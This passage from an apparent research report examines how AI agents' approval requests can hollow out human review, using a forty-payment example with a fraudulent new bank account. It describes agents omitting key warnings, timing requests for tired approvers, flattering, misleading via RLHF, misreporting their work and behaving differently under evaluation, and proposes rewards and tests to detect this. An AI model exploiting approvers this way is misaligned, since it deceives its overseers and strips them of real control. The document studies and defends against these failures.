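Training could make such omissions more common through a loop that Mitchell and colleagues propose, in which tired approvers accept smooth requests and developers reward the agent for each approval. The agent then makes smoother requests, which approvers scrutinize less, so the next round of training includes even more careless approvals.

The loop is a hypothesis, and its first step has better support than the rest. Some developers are advised to learn from approvals. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that an agent could stop asking about a type of action the user always approves, and that developers could train on thumbs-up ratings. Such advice doesn't show that any large developer trains agents on approval clicks.

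A small difference in approval rates could have a large effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's responses and training favours the kind they prefer. In the idealised version, training changes the probability p of a response y according to

p_after(y) ∝ p_before(y) × e^(β × r(y))

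where r(y) is the reward for the response and β is how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose an agent writes full requests half of the time and clean ones the other half, and tired managers approve 80% of the full ones and 97% of the clean ones. If the reward is the chance of approval and β is 10, the odds of a clean request rise by a factor of e^1.7, or about 5.5. The agent now writes clean requests 85% of the time. If careful managers refused clean requests more often than full ones, the same formula would push the agent towards full ones.

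### The nearest evidence

Research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with people even when they are wrong, offers some evidence for the loop. Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models, which predict people's preferences, on prompts in which users stated a mistaken belief. On roughly 30–40% of these prompts, responses that agreed with the mistake scored higher on average than responses that corrected it. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses then produced more agreement on those prompts and less on the others. So whether training on preferences makes a model more or less sycophantic depends on what people reward.

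Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but haven't tested, that people reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own questions, because they may share the mistake in the question. If this is correct, training on approvals could be even riskier, because the approver is often the user who gave the agent the task.

Sycophancy could also make an approver's questions less useful. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers, even though the question contains no new information. A finance manager who asks this about row 27 wants the agent to check the records, but the agent might withdraw a correct warning instead.

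An early experiment seemed to show directly that feedback training makes wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long stories, or its computer programs. People approved more of the model's work after it was trained, but the work was hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the stories and 18 for the programs.

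In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems with this experiment. The software had cut the stories so short that about 87% no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model didn't see the stories at all. The model being trained could hardly learn to answer correctly, so it may have learned to persuade instead. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model with the shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the original result was fragile even when only the model changed. They fixed only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study.

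They still accept that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people, and say this has happened in real products trained on users' ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) notes.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides closer evidence because it measured people's decisions. The researchers trained two versions of a shopping assistant, using a language model to simulate the customers. The first version learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and the second from ratings given after the simulated customer saw whether the product met their needs. When 200 people tested the assistants, immediate ratings slightly favored the worse one. The first version was rated 3.74 out of 5 and the second 3.69, but the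 regret rate was 64% with the first and 23% with the second.

In similar shopping tests, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that feedback training increased both satisfaction and misleading language. This included paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression. The summary "Forty payments to existing suppliers" is also paltering.

### Four possible rewards

A developer could train an agent on one of four rewards when it prepares the forty payments:

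- **Approval:** the number of payments approved, divided by forty.
- **Outcome:** the money lost to fraud and delays, counted as a negative number.
- **Disclosure:** the number of relevant facts the agent mentions, divided by the number it knows.
- **Decision accuracy:** the average of two shares, the sound payments the manager approves and the unsound ones she refuses.

Suppose the new account is the only relevant fact, and each delayed payment costs £30. The right decision is to hold row 27 until someone has phoned the supplier, even if the email later turns out to be genuine. The table shows how four ways of presenting the payments would score.

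| What the agent does | What the manager does | Approval | Outcome, genuine email | Outcome, fraudulent email | Disclosure | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the new account | Approves all forty | 1.000 | £0 | −£18,600 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Presents row 27 separately and explains why | Approves 39 and holds one | 0.975 | −£30 | −£30 | 1 | 1 |
| Puts a warning on every row | Stops reading and approves all forty | 1.000 | £0 | −£18,600 | 1 | 0.5 |
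| Calls the whole batch suspicious because of row 27 | Refuses all forty | 0 | −£1,200 | −£1,200 | 1 | 0.5 |

**Rewarding approval** penalises the agent for giving the one warning that matters. It also encourages nagging, because an agent that asks again until the manager gives in gets the same reward as one that persuades her the first time. The developer could penalise repeated requests, but the summary without the warning would still earn more reward than the honest one. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which proposes rewards that account for the burden of interrupting people, warns against automatically maximising their trust or acceptance.

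**Rewarding the outcome** works better if the developer records the rare disaster. At the 5% chance of fraud assumed earlier, holding the payment costs far less on average than not mentioning the new account. But an agent that doesn't mention it does better 19 times out of 20. If the developer logs the batch as a success before the fraud comes to light, the agent learns that warnings cost £30 and prevent nothing. Liang and colleagues' method avoids the wait by simulating what happens next, but the simulation would have to include invoice fraud.

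An outcome reward also does not depend on who made the decision. Suppose the agent thinks the manager is too cautious and hides a fact that would make her refuse a good payment. The money arrives on time and the agent receives the full reward, even though it has taken the decision away from her.

**Rewarding disclosure** is the most direct way to teach the duty to disclose, but an agent can get full marks by warning about everything. Subtracting 0.05 for each needless warning would lower the score of an agent that warns on every row from 1 to −0.95. The developer would have to define "needless" across thousands of tasks, and the agent could still bury the important fact in the last line.

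Even complete, well-organised facts don't guarantee a good decision. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people made the right decision 80.8% of the time with the ledger, 77.5% with the plain log and about 68% with the conventional prompt. These results support rewarding disclosure, but only as a means to better decisions.

**Rewarding decision accuracy** comes closest to what an approval checkpoint is for, but the result depends on how accuracy is scored. If the reward were just the share of correct decisions, an agent that left out the new account would still score 39 out of 40, because nearly all the payments are fine. Averaging the share of good payments approved with the share of fraudulent ones refused prevents this. If mistakes were weighted by their cost, one fraud would count as much as 620 delays, so an agent that couldn't get the manager to notice row 27 would score higher by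 frightening her into refusing everything.

The agent could also tell her what to do. If it writes "Approve thirty-nine and hold row 27" and she obeys, it scores a perfect 1, even if she has considered nothing. She would obey just as readily if the agent had missed the fraud. The training therefore needs cases where the agent's recommendation is wrong and a careful person could notice from the facts in the request. That requires many decisions with known answers, made by real people or by simulated approvers who make human mistakes.

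A sensible combination would give the agent no reward for approval itself, reward disclosure but penalize needless warnings, and use the more expensive decision tests to check whether the disclosures help. Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue that developers should train on approvals only if they check those approvals against independent measures of how well people are reviewing.

### Rewarding honesty separately

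The pressure to finish a task doesn't have to affect an agent's report on it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early method for training models to report when they break instructions or take unintended shortcuts. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, GPT-5 sometimes had to report, after a task, whether it had followed OpenAI's safety policy. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI researchers explain that the reward for this report depends only on its honesty. A model that cheated on the task keeps its original reward and can earn another by admitting that it cheated, so it has less reason to lie.

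For the forty payments, the agent could write its summary and then a separate note on what the summary left out. The manager would have to see the note before she approves, because learning of the omission after the money was sent wouldn't bring it back. The agent would also still have a reason to write a misleading summary, since it would keep the reward for that summary. The developer would need a way to recognise an honest note, which is hardest when the omission is subtle.

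### When to ask, and how often

A reward for asking questions has to balance missed questions against needless ones. *PACT* (2026) proposes one for robots that help people. The robot gets 1 if it rightly doesn't ask and −1 if it should have asked but didn't. Each question carries a small penalty c, so a useful question scores 1 − c and a needless one −c.

Let p be the chance that a question is needed. Asking then earns p − c on average, and not asking earns 1 − 2p. The robot does better by asking when

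p > (1 + c) / 3

If c is 0.1, the agent should ask only when p is above about 37%, so it wouldn't ask about an account with a 5% chance of fraud. To make asking worthwhile at 5%, the penalty for a missed question would have to be at least 20 instead of 1. A penalty that large would make the agent ask needlessly about trivial actions, so the penalty should depend on what is at stake. *PACT* also limits how many questions the robot can ask each day, which is a useful safeguard if the reward is wrong.

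The right number of confirmations can also follow from a more general goal. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) considers a robot that aims to keep people able to achieve whatever they want. In one example, a person chooses between two options but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and each further question makes the result slightly less valuable. The robot does best by asking, checking once, and then acting, which scores 0.964, compared with 0.89 for no checks and 0.958 for two.

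This supports raising a concern once instead of nagging, but the calculation assumes a person's mistakes are independent of each other. If the finance manager presses Enter by reflex, she may do the same at the second prompt. Giving her a new fact would probably help more than asking the same question again.

### Principles and examples

Developers can also teach this conduct through written principles like those in Claude's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. A principle such as "tell the approver what would change her decision" covers cases that nobody thought to include in training. But it affects the model only through the examples and rewards that developers build from it. If they reward every completed payment run, even when the agent didn't tell the approver what would have changed her decision, the reward will work against the principle.

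Training on examples teaches more specific behaviour. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that operates a phone and learned from examples when to involve the user. If an instruction is ambiguous, the agent asks one question. If the next step is a payment or a deletion, it stops at that screen, hands control back and gives the user the information needed to decide. The developers then added reinforcement learning because the examples could cover only a fraction of the obstacles on a real phone.

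An agent trained on examples of new bank accounts might learn to mention only new bank accounts, and fail to mention that an old supplier has doubled its prices. Developers can reduce this risk by varying the reason a payment is unusual, and by including batches where nothing is wrong and the right approval request is short.

The conduct also has to last through a long task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that took unwanted actions during limited internal use. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as tasks went on, and that training this skill kept a model aligned for longer. If an agent has forgotten by Friday that the manager told it on Monday to ring new suppliers, it needs better recall of her instructions rather than better principles.

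### Should the agent know when its approver is tired?

To maintain real review, an agent has to predict when the manager will miss something, and it could use the same prediction to get a bad payment through. A better model of her attention would help it do either. An agent rewarded for accurate decisions would present the request in the form that makes her most likely to notice the new account, while one rewarded for approval would choose the form that makes her least likely to notice it.

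Good training therefore doesn't remove the danger. A later round of training might reward speed, or an attacker might take control of an agent that can already predict when the manager stops reading. Keeping agents from learning to predict this isn't realistic either. Language models are trained on plenty of text about how people skim tables and rush before deadlines, so they can make reasonable guesses even without data on this manager.

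Live data about her is easier to restrict. The harness could measure how long she spends on each request and slow the requests or suggest a break, without passing the measurements to the agent. The agent would supply what it knows about the payments, including that row 27 is unusual. This is less flexible than letting one system do both, but it makes it harder for the agent to time a bad request for when she is least attentive. The agent doesn't need to know anything about her attention to meet its duties to disclose and not to exploit.

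Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether an agent's style changes as its approver tires, for example by becoming more confident or easier to skim. The change could be harmless, since a tired manager may need a shorter summary, so the company should look at what the shorter version leaves out. If the evening summaries still warn her about every new account, the agent may be helping her concentrate, but if the warnings become rarer as she tires, it may have learned to take advantage of her.

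## How to test whether an agent keeps approval meaningful

A company can test whether its agent is using evening summaries to help a tired manager or to take advantage of her. The approval rate, which the company probably already has, won't settle the question. If one request in a thousand is bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests, while someone who approves without looking approves 100%.

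Testers get better evidence by planting faults, describing the same action in different ways, letting the agent choose how to present its approval requests, and comparing those requests with the log of its actions.

### Planted faults

In a planted-fault test, someone adds a known problem to otherwise normal work and counts how often the approver stops it. The test harness blocks the harmful action even if she approves it, and the company tells her about the test afterwards. The main measures are the unsafe approval rate and the legitimate approval rate.

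To test the agent, the company should put the new bank account in the supplier database, where the agent will come across it, and let the agent write the request. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, software instead replaced the text of a finished prompt, so Claude had no chance to warn anyone and the experiment didn't measure how it writes requests.

The planted fault also has to be one that causes no visible failure. In the controlled study in *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers readily spotted an agent's bad code when it caused a visible failure, but often missed defects that didn't. A company that plants only obvious faults will overestimate its reviewers.

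Where software screens requests before a person sees them, the test should cover both the software and the person, because even a careful reviewer can't catch a flaw in something they never receive. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both AI monitors and human reviewers. They report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of internal agent activity a week and that people review about 50 of them.

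Planted faults have to be rare to be realistic, so they produce evidence slowly. If the finance manager gets one planted payment a fortnight, estimating an unsafe approval rate of about 25% to within ten percentage points takes 72 planted payments, or almost three years. The company could get results faster by pooling many approvers, but it would learn little about any one of them. People who know about the tests may also look harder than usual, or assume that a real fraud is another test.

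### Telling better judgement from more caution

An approver can catch more bad requests because she recognises them better, or because she refuses more requests of every kind. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies the theory to people who monitor AI systems, and distinguishes whether the relevant cues are accessible from whether the person notices them.

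Let H be the share of bad requests that reviewers refuse, and F the share of good requests that they refuse. The function z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The standard formulas, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives them, are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

D-prime measures how well reviewers tell bad requests from good ones. A reviewer who refuses both at the same rate scores 0. The criterion measures how readily reviewers refuse. A positive value means they lean towards approving, and the value falls as they refuse more readily.

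With the conventional prompt in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people refused 45.0% of the bad requests and 8.3% of the good ones. So d′ is −0.126 + 1.383, or about 1.26, and c is half of 0.126 + 1.383, or about 0.75. The same calculation for every screen gives:

| Screen | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
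| Prompt with exact arguments | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Chronological log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Ledger | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

Both numbers changed. People with more information seem to have judged better, and they also became more willing to refuse. If they had only become more cautious, with d′ still at 1.26, they would have had to refuse about 29% of the good requests to catch the same 75.8% of bad ones, twice as many good requests as they refused with the ledger.

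The evidence for better judgement is weaker than it looks in the table. If every decision is treated as independent, d′ rises by 0.52 from the conventional prompt to the ledger (95% interval about −0.02 to 1.06), and the criterion falls by 0.57 (0.30 to 0.84). The evidence that people refused more readily is therefore stronger than the evidence that they judged better. Between the log and the ledger, d′ rises by only 0.17 (−0.35 to 0.69). These figures also pool people who may differ in caution, which tends to make d′ look lower than it is for a typical person.

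More caution is worth having only if bad requests are common enough. With the earlier figures of £18,600 for a fraud and £30 for a delay, switching from the conventional prompt to the ledger saves money only if more than about one payment in 3,300 is bad. Below that rate, the extra delays cost more than the fraud they prevent, even before counting the manager's time.

### How many decisions are enough?

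People approved 24.2% of the bad requests with the ledger and 32.5% with the log. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

That comes to roughly 450 independent decisions on bad requests for each screen. The study had 120, which gave it about a 30% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

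Decisions by the same person aren't independent, though, because some people approve nearly everything. If each person makes m decisions and the correlation between them is ρ, the required number of decisions is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With six bad requests per person and a correlation of 0.1, that factor is 1.5, so each screen needs about 675 decisions from 113 people, compared with the 20 people per screen in the study.

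Tests that use logs instead of people have the same problem. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found correlations of 0.08 to 0.16 between coding sessions from the same project and widened their margins of error accordingly. Running one payment task a thousand times gives much weaker evidence than running a thousand different tasks.

### The same action in different words

To find out how an agent's wording affects approvers, a tester can show some people the agent's request and others a neutral template that describes the same action. Two versions aren't enough to explain a difference, because the template may contain facts that the agent left out. A third version solves this:

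1. The request as the agent wrote it.
2. A plain template with only the facts in the agent's request.
3. A plain template with every relevant fact the agent had.

If people approve more bad payments with the agent's request than with a plain version of the same facts, the request's emphasis or tone is probably the cause. If they do equally badly with both but better with the full template, the agent left out something they needed. The full template will usually be longer, so some people should see a version padded with irrelevant detail to check whether length alone makes a difference. Li and colleagues used a similar control when they added missing facts to agents' messages.

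*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with five language models as reviewers. The models judged whether an assistant's restaurant recommendations met a customer's requirements, and they always had the evidence needed to spot a bad one. The experiment varied only the assistant's account of how it had checked its work and whether each piece of evidence named the restaurant it described.

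Where the evidence didn't name the restaurant, the models rejected at least 99% of the bad recommendations however elaborate the account was. But they rejected 39% of the good ones when given no account and 60% when given the most elaborate one, which falsely claimed to have checked the requirement that the bad recommendation broke. Accuracy therefore fell from 80% to 70%. The models had become more likely to reject recommendations in general (the criterion moved from −0.94 to −1.58) but no worse at telling good ones from bad (d′ rose slightly, from 2.42 to 2.68). A developer who saw only the accuracy might have concluded that their judgement had worsened and tried to fix that.

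Kodathala and colleagues also compared an agent's wording with trusted descriptions, but they used models and simulated approvers. No published study appears to have made this comparison with people. The test's main weakness is the neutral template. Someone has to decide which facts are relevant and in what order to present them, and a careless template could steer people as much as the agent does. Several people who don't know which agent is being tested should write the templates and agree on them beforehand.

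### What the agent does when it can choose

Tests with planted faults or matched wording measure the effect on approvers, but they reveal little about why the agent presents a request as it does. In a free-choice test, the evaluator lets the agent choose how to group, order and time its requests and which defaults to set, then changes one thing about the agent's situation and checks whether those choices change.

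For example, the agent prepares the same forty payments in four situations. Its instructions say the company judges it either by payments approved or by errors caught, and the manager either has just started work or has just answered sixty requests in a row, each within two seconds. The tester records whether the agent presents row 27 separately and mentions the new account, which answer it preselects, and when it sends the request. If the agent omits the warning or sends the request at 4:50 only when the manager seems tired, it is probably exploiting her tiredness.

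A test must change one thing and keep everything else the same. *The Agent Knew* (2026) does this with agents' final reports by adding a single message and regenerating the report from an otherwise identical state, with the same random seed. One such message, a general reminder to check the report against the actions taken, increased lying. An instruction that sounds helpful can therefore have the opposite effect, so testers should try each one in several wordings.

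The harness's instructions also need to stay fixed. When Chu replaced a vague sentence about approval with a clearer one, the change affected agents' notes to themselves as well as their requests. In 76 of 1,862 matched pairs of notes, only the note written under the vague sentence contained an invented restriction, while in 14 pairs only the note written under the clearer sentence did. A tester who compared two agents in different harnesses could easily mistake such an effect for a difference in character.

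Free-choice tests are cheap to run because they need no human approvers, but they have two serious limits. First, the agent is told that the company counts approvals but isn't trained on them, so a developer who wants to test the feedback loop has to compare versions of the model from before and after such training. Second, the agent may recognise the test. Pistillo and colleagues warn that models are increasingly able to detect evaluation and behave differently. Using realistic files helps, and so does checking records of ordinary work for the same patterns.

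### Checking the request against the log

A reviewer can check an agent's claims against the log without knowing the agent's motives. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the records of the work. They found that 37% of the reports contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support. They also examined a separate set of claims that agents had admitted were wrong after users challenged them, and 69% of these overstated what the work had achieved. One agent reported that a new version of a program was "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for the old version.

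They also built an automated checker, FaithDetector, using the model GPT-6 Astra. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When simply asked to find unfaithful claims, the same model found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

Those results depend on how common unfaithful claims are. About a fifth of the claims in the test were unfaithful, and FaithDetector wrongly flagged about 2% of the faithful ones. If only one claim in a hundred were unfaithful and the error rates stayed the same, about seven in ten flagged claims would be faithful. Approval requests may also differ from finished reports, because they describe what an agent is about to do.

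A check for false claims would miss the problem in row 27, because "Forty payments to existing suppliers, all matched to invoices" is true. The tester also has to list the relevant facts in the log and look for each one in the request. Li and colleagues offer a good scoring rule, which counts a disclosure only if an exact quote from the agent's message supports it. But a warning in the last line would still get full marks, so the rule can't replace a test with readers.

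Language models can do much of the checking, but people have to check the models. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared a model's verdicts with a human coder's on 99 claims. The model accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human judged unsupported, and the researchers drew no conclusions from that measure.

The log may record too little. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned. With such a log, the company could prove that its agent looked up the packaging supplier, but not that the agent had seen the date the account changed.

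### Signals from everyday use

Between tests, a company can watch for signs that review is failing, such as review times that are too short for the complexity of the request. Reading forty rows at two seconds each takes 80 seconds, so a manager who approves the table after four seconds can't have read it. A long review time doesn't prove that she read it, because she may have been away from her desk while the request was open. Pistillo and colleagues also include time to review among their proposed measures.

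A manager who never refuses, asks a question or clicks on the evidence over thousands of varied requests probably isn't weighing them. But one who often does these things may still look in the wrong places, as programmers did in *Looks Fine to Me*, which also recorded their gaze and heart activity. Faster review can be ambiguous too, as it was with the new display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested.

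These signals also become less useful once people's jobs depend on them. If the company expects approvers to refuse 3% of requests and only one request in a thousand is bad, at least 29 of every 30 refusals will be wrong. If it sets a minimum reading time, approvers learn to leave the window open without reading. Collecting these signals can also become the workplace surveillance that Mitchell and colleagues warned about.

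A company can limit the harm of monitoring reviewers by using only data the harness already records, reporting it by team instead of by individual, and keeping it out of performance reviews. Tracking a finance manager's eyes or heartbeat to protect a payment run would be disproportionate. If a team's review times halve while its requests stay just as complicated, the company should send the team fewer requests or run a planted-fault test rather than treat the timing alone as proof of carelessness.

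### Can models stand in for approvers?

Testing an agent with human approvers is slow and expensive, so developers often use language models to play the approvers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 real people on 165 customer service tasks. On a scale where 100 means a perfect match with people's behaviour and ratings, the best model scored 76.0, while people compared with each other scored 92.7.

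The models cooperated too readily and gave the agents higher ratings than people did. When an agent made a mistake, the models tended to change course without objecting, which is a serious flaw in a simulated approver because its most important job is to object. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic.

The choice of model to play the user also affects the result. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that changing this model shifted an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. A simulator can even favour a particular agent without anyone noticing. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) reports that deliberately introducing such favouritism changed the agents' scores and rankings, but none of the three evaluation suites examined detected it.

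Simulated approvers might get the direction of an effect wrong. Several of the models that Chen and colleagues tested became more suspicious when they read a detailed account of an assistant's checks, whereas explanations made people more accepting in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. The tasks were different, so this isn't a direct comparison. Fatigue is harder still to simulate, because a model doesn't get tired as the day goes on, so a developer has to build the tiredness in, as Turan did.

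Models are still useful for checking whether a request contains enough information. If a capable model reads every word and finds no reason to question row 27, the manager probably won't find one either. If the model does find one, she could still miss it, and only a test with people can show how often that happens.

### What existing benchmarks measure

No published benchmark appears to score how an agent words, groups and times its approval requests, or which answers it preselects. The closest benchmarks mostly measure whether an agent asks at all.

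*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios in which they had to act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. The scenarios include 48 pairs designed to differ in one feature, such as whether a deletion is permanent. A simple keyword rule, written after seeing the scenarios, agreed with human judges more often than eight of the ten models did. But the rule's answer changed in only nine of the 48 pairs, so it matched the judges without responding to most of the differences that should matter. Every model also asked less often when it carried out the task than when it judged a proposed action, with one model's rate falling from 47.5% to 4.2%, so an agent's opinion about when to ask is a poor guide to what it will do.

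*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) uses 286 tasks to test whether agents exceed their authority. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tests personal agents on consent, among other things. In 22% of the relevant episodes, the agents submitted a detail that the user had asked to be consulted about. Models that followed the user's wishes best generally asked fewer unnecessary questions, so frequent requests aren't a sign that an agent respects the user.

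*HAS-Bench* (2026) comes closest to judging the request itself. A language model gives each request for authorisation a score from 0 to 2, depending on whether it is timely, concerns something that needs a person's decision and isn't trivial. A slanted summary of a payment that needs approval could still get full marks.

### A minimal test suite

A developer could start with 50 kinds of task, such as payments, deletions, emails and changes to access rights, each in a harmless and a harmful version. The agent should use tools to carry out the tasks, and the fact that makes an action harmful should be somewhere the agent will look.

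The free-choice test would run every version ten times in each of the four situations described earlier, for a total of 4,000 runs. Software would then compare the requests with the logs, and people would check a sample of its verdicts.

The test with approvers would split about 340 people equally among the agent's wording, the plain template with the same facts and the full template. Each person would review 60 requests, six of them harmful, which would take a little over half an hour at the ledger's median pace. One harmful request in ten is still far more than most companies see, but it is more realistic than one in two. An automated check would judge the same actions without a person. Finally, a company would plant a few faults in real work over several months to see whether the laboratory results hold there too.

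The developer should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. The results would bear on each view as follows:

| View | Results in its favour | Results against it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents should keep approval real | Approvers judge better with the agent's requests than with the full template, and its warnings survive when it is judged by approvals or the approver seems tired | The agent's wording adds nothing to the full template, or its warnings disappear under pressure |
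| Interfaces and organisations should protect approval | Approvers judge at least as well with the full template as with the agent's requests, even when an attacker has misled the agent | Approvers still miss most harmful requests with the full template, or the deciding fact is often missing from the log |
| Automated checks should replace most approvals | The check catches as many harmful actions as approvers do without blocking more harmless ones, and approvers catch little that it misses | Approvers with good requests catch many of the actions that the check misses |

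If agents stop giving warnings under pressure, that is a reason to rely less on current agents and to train them better. Results may differ between kinds of task. A template could work well for payments, where the important facts fit into a few fields, while the agent's own explanation could help more with an unusual request to share files. The developer should therefore report results separately for each kind of task. The developer should also repeat the free-choice and log tests whenever the model changes, because new training can bring back a habit that earlier training removed.
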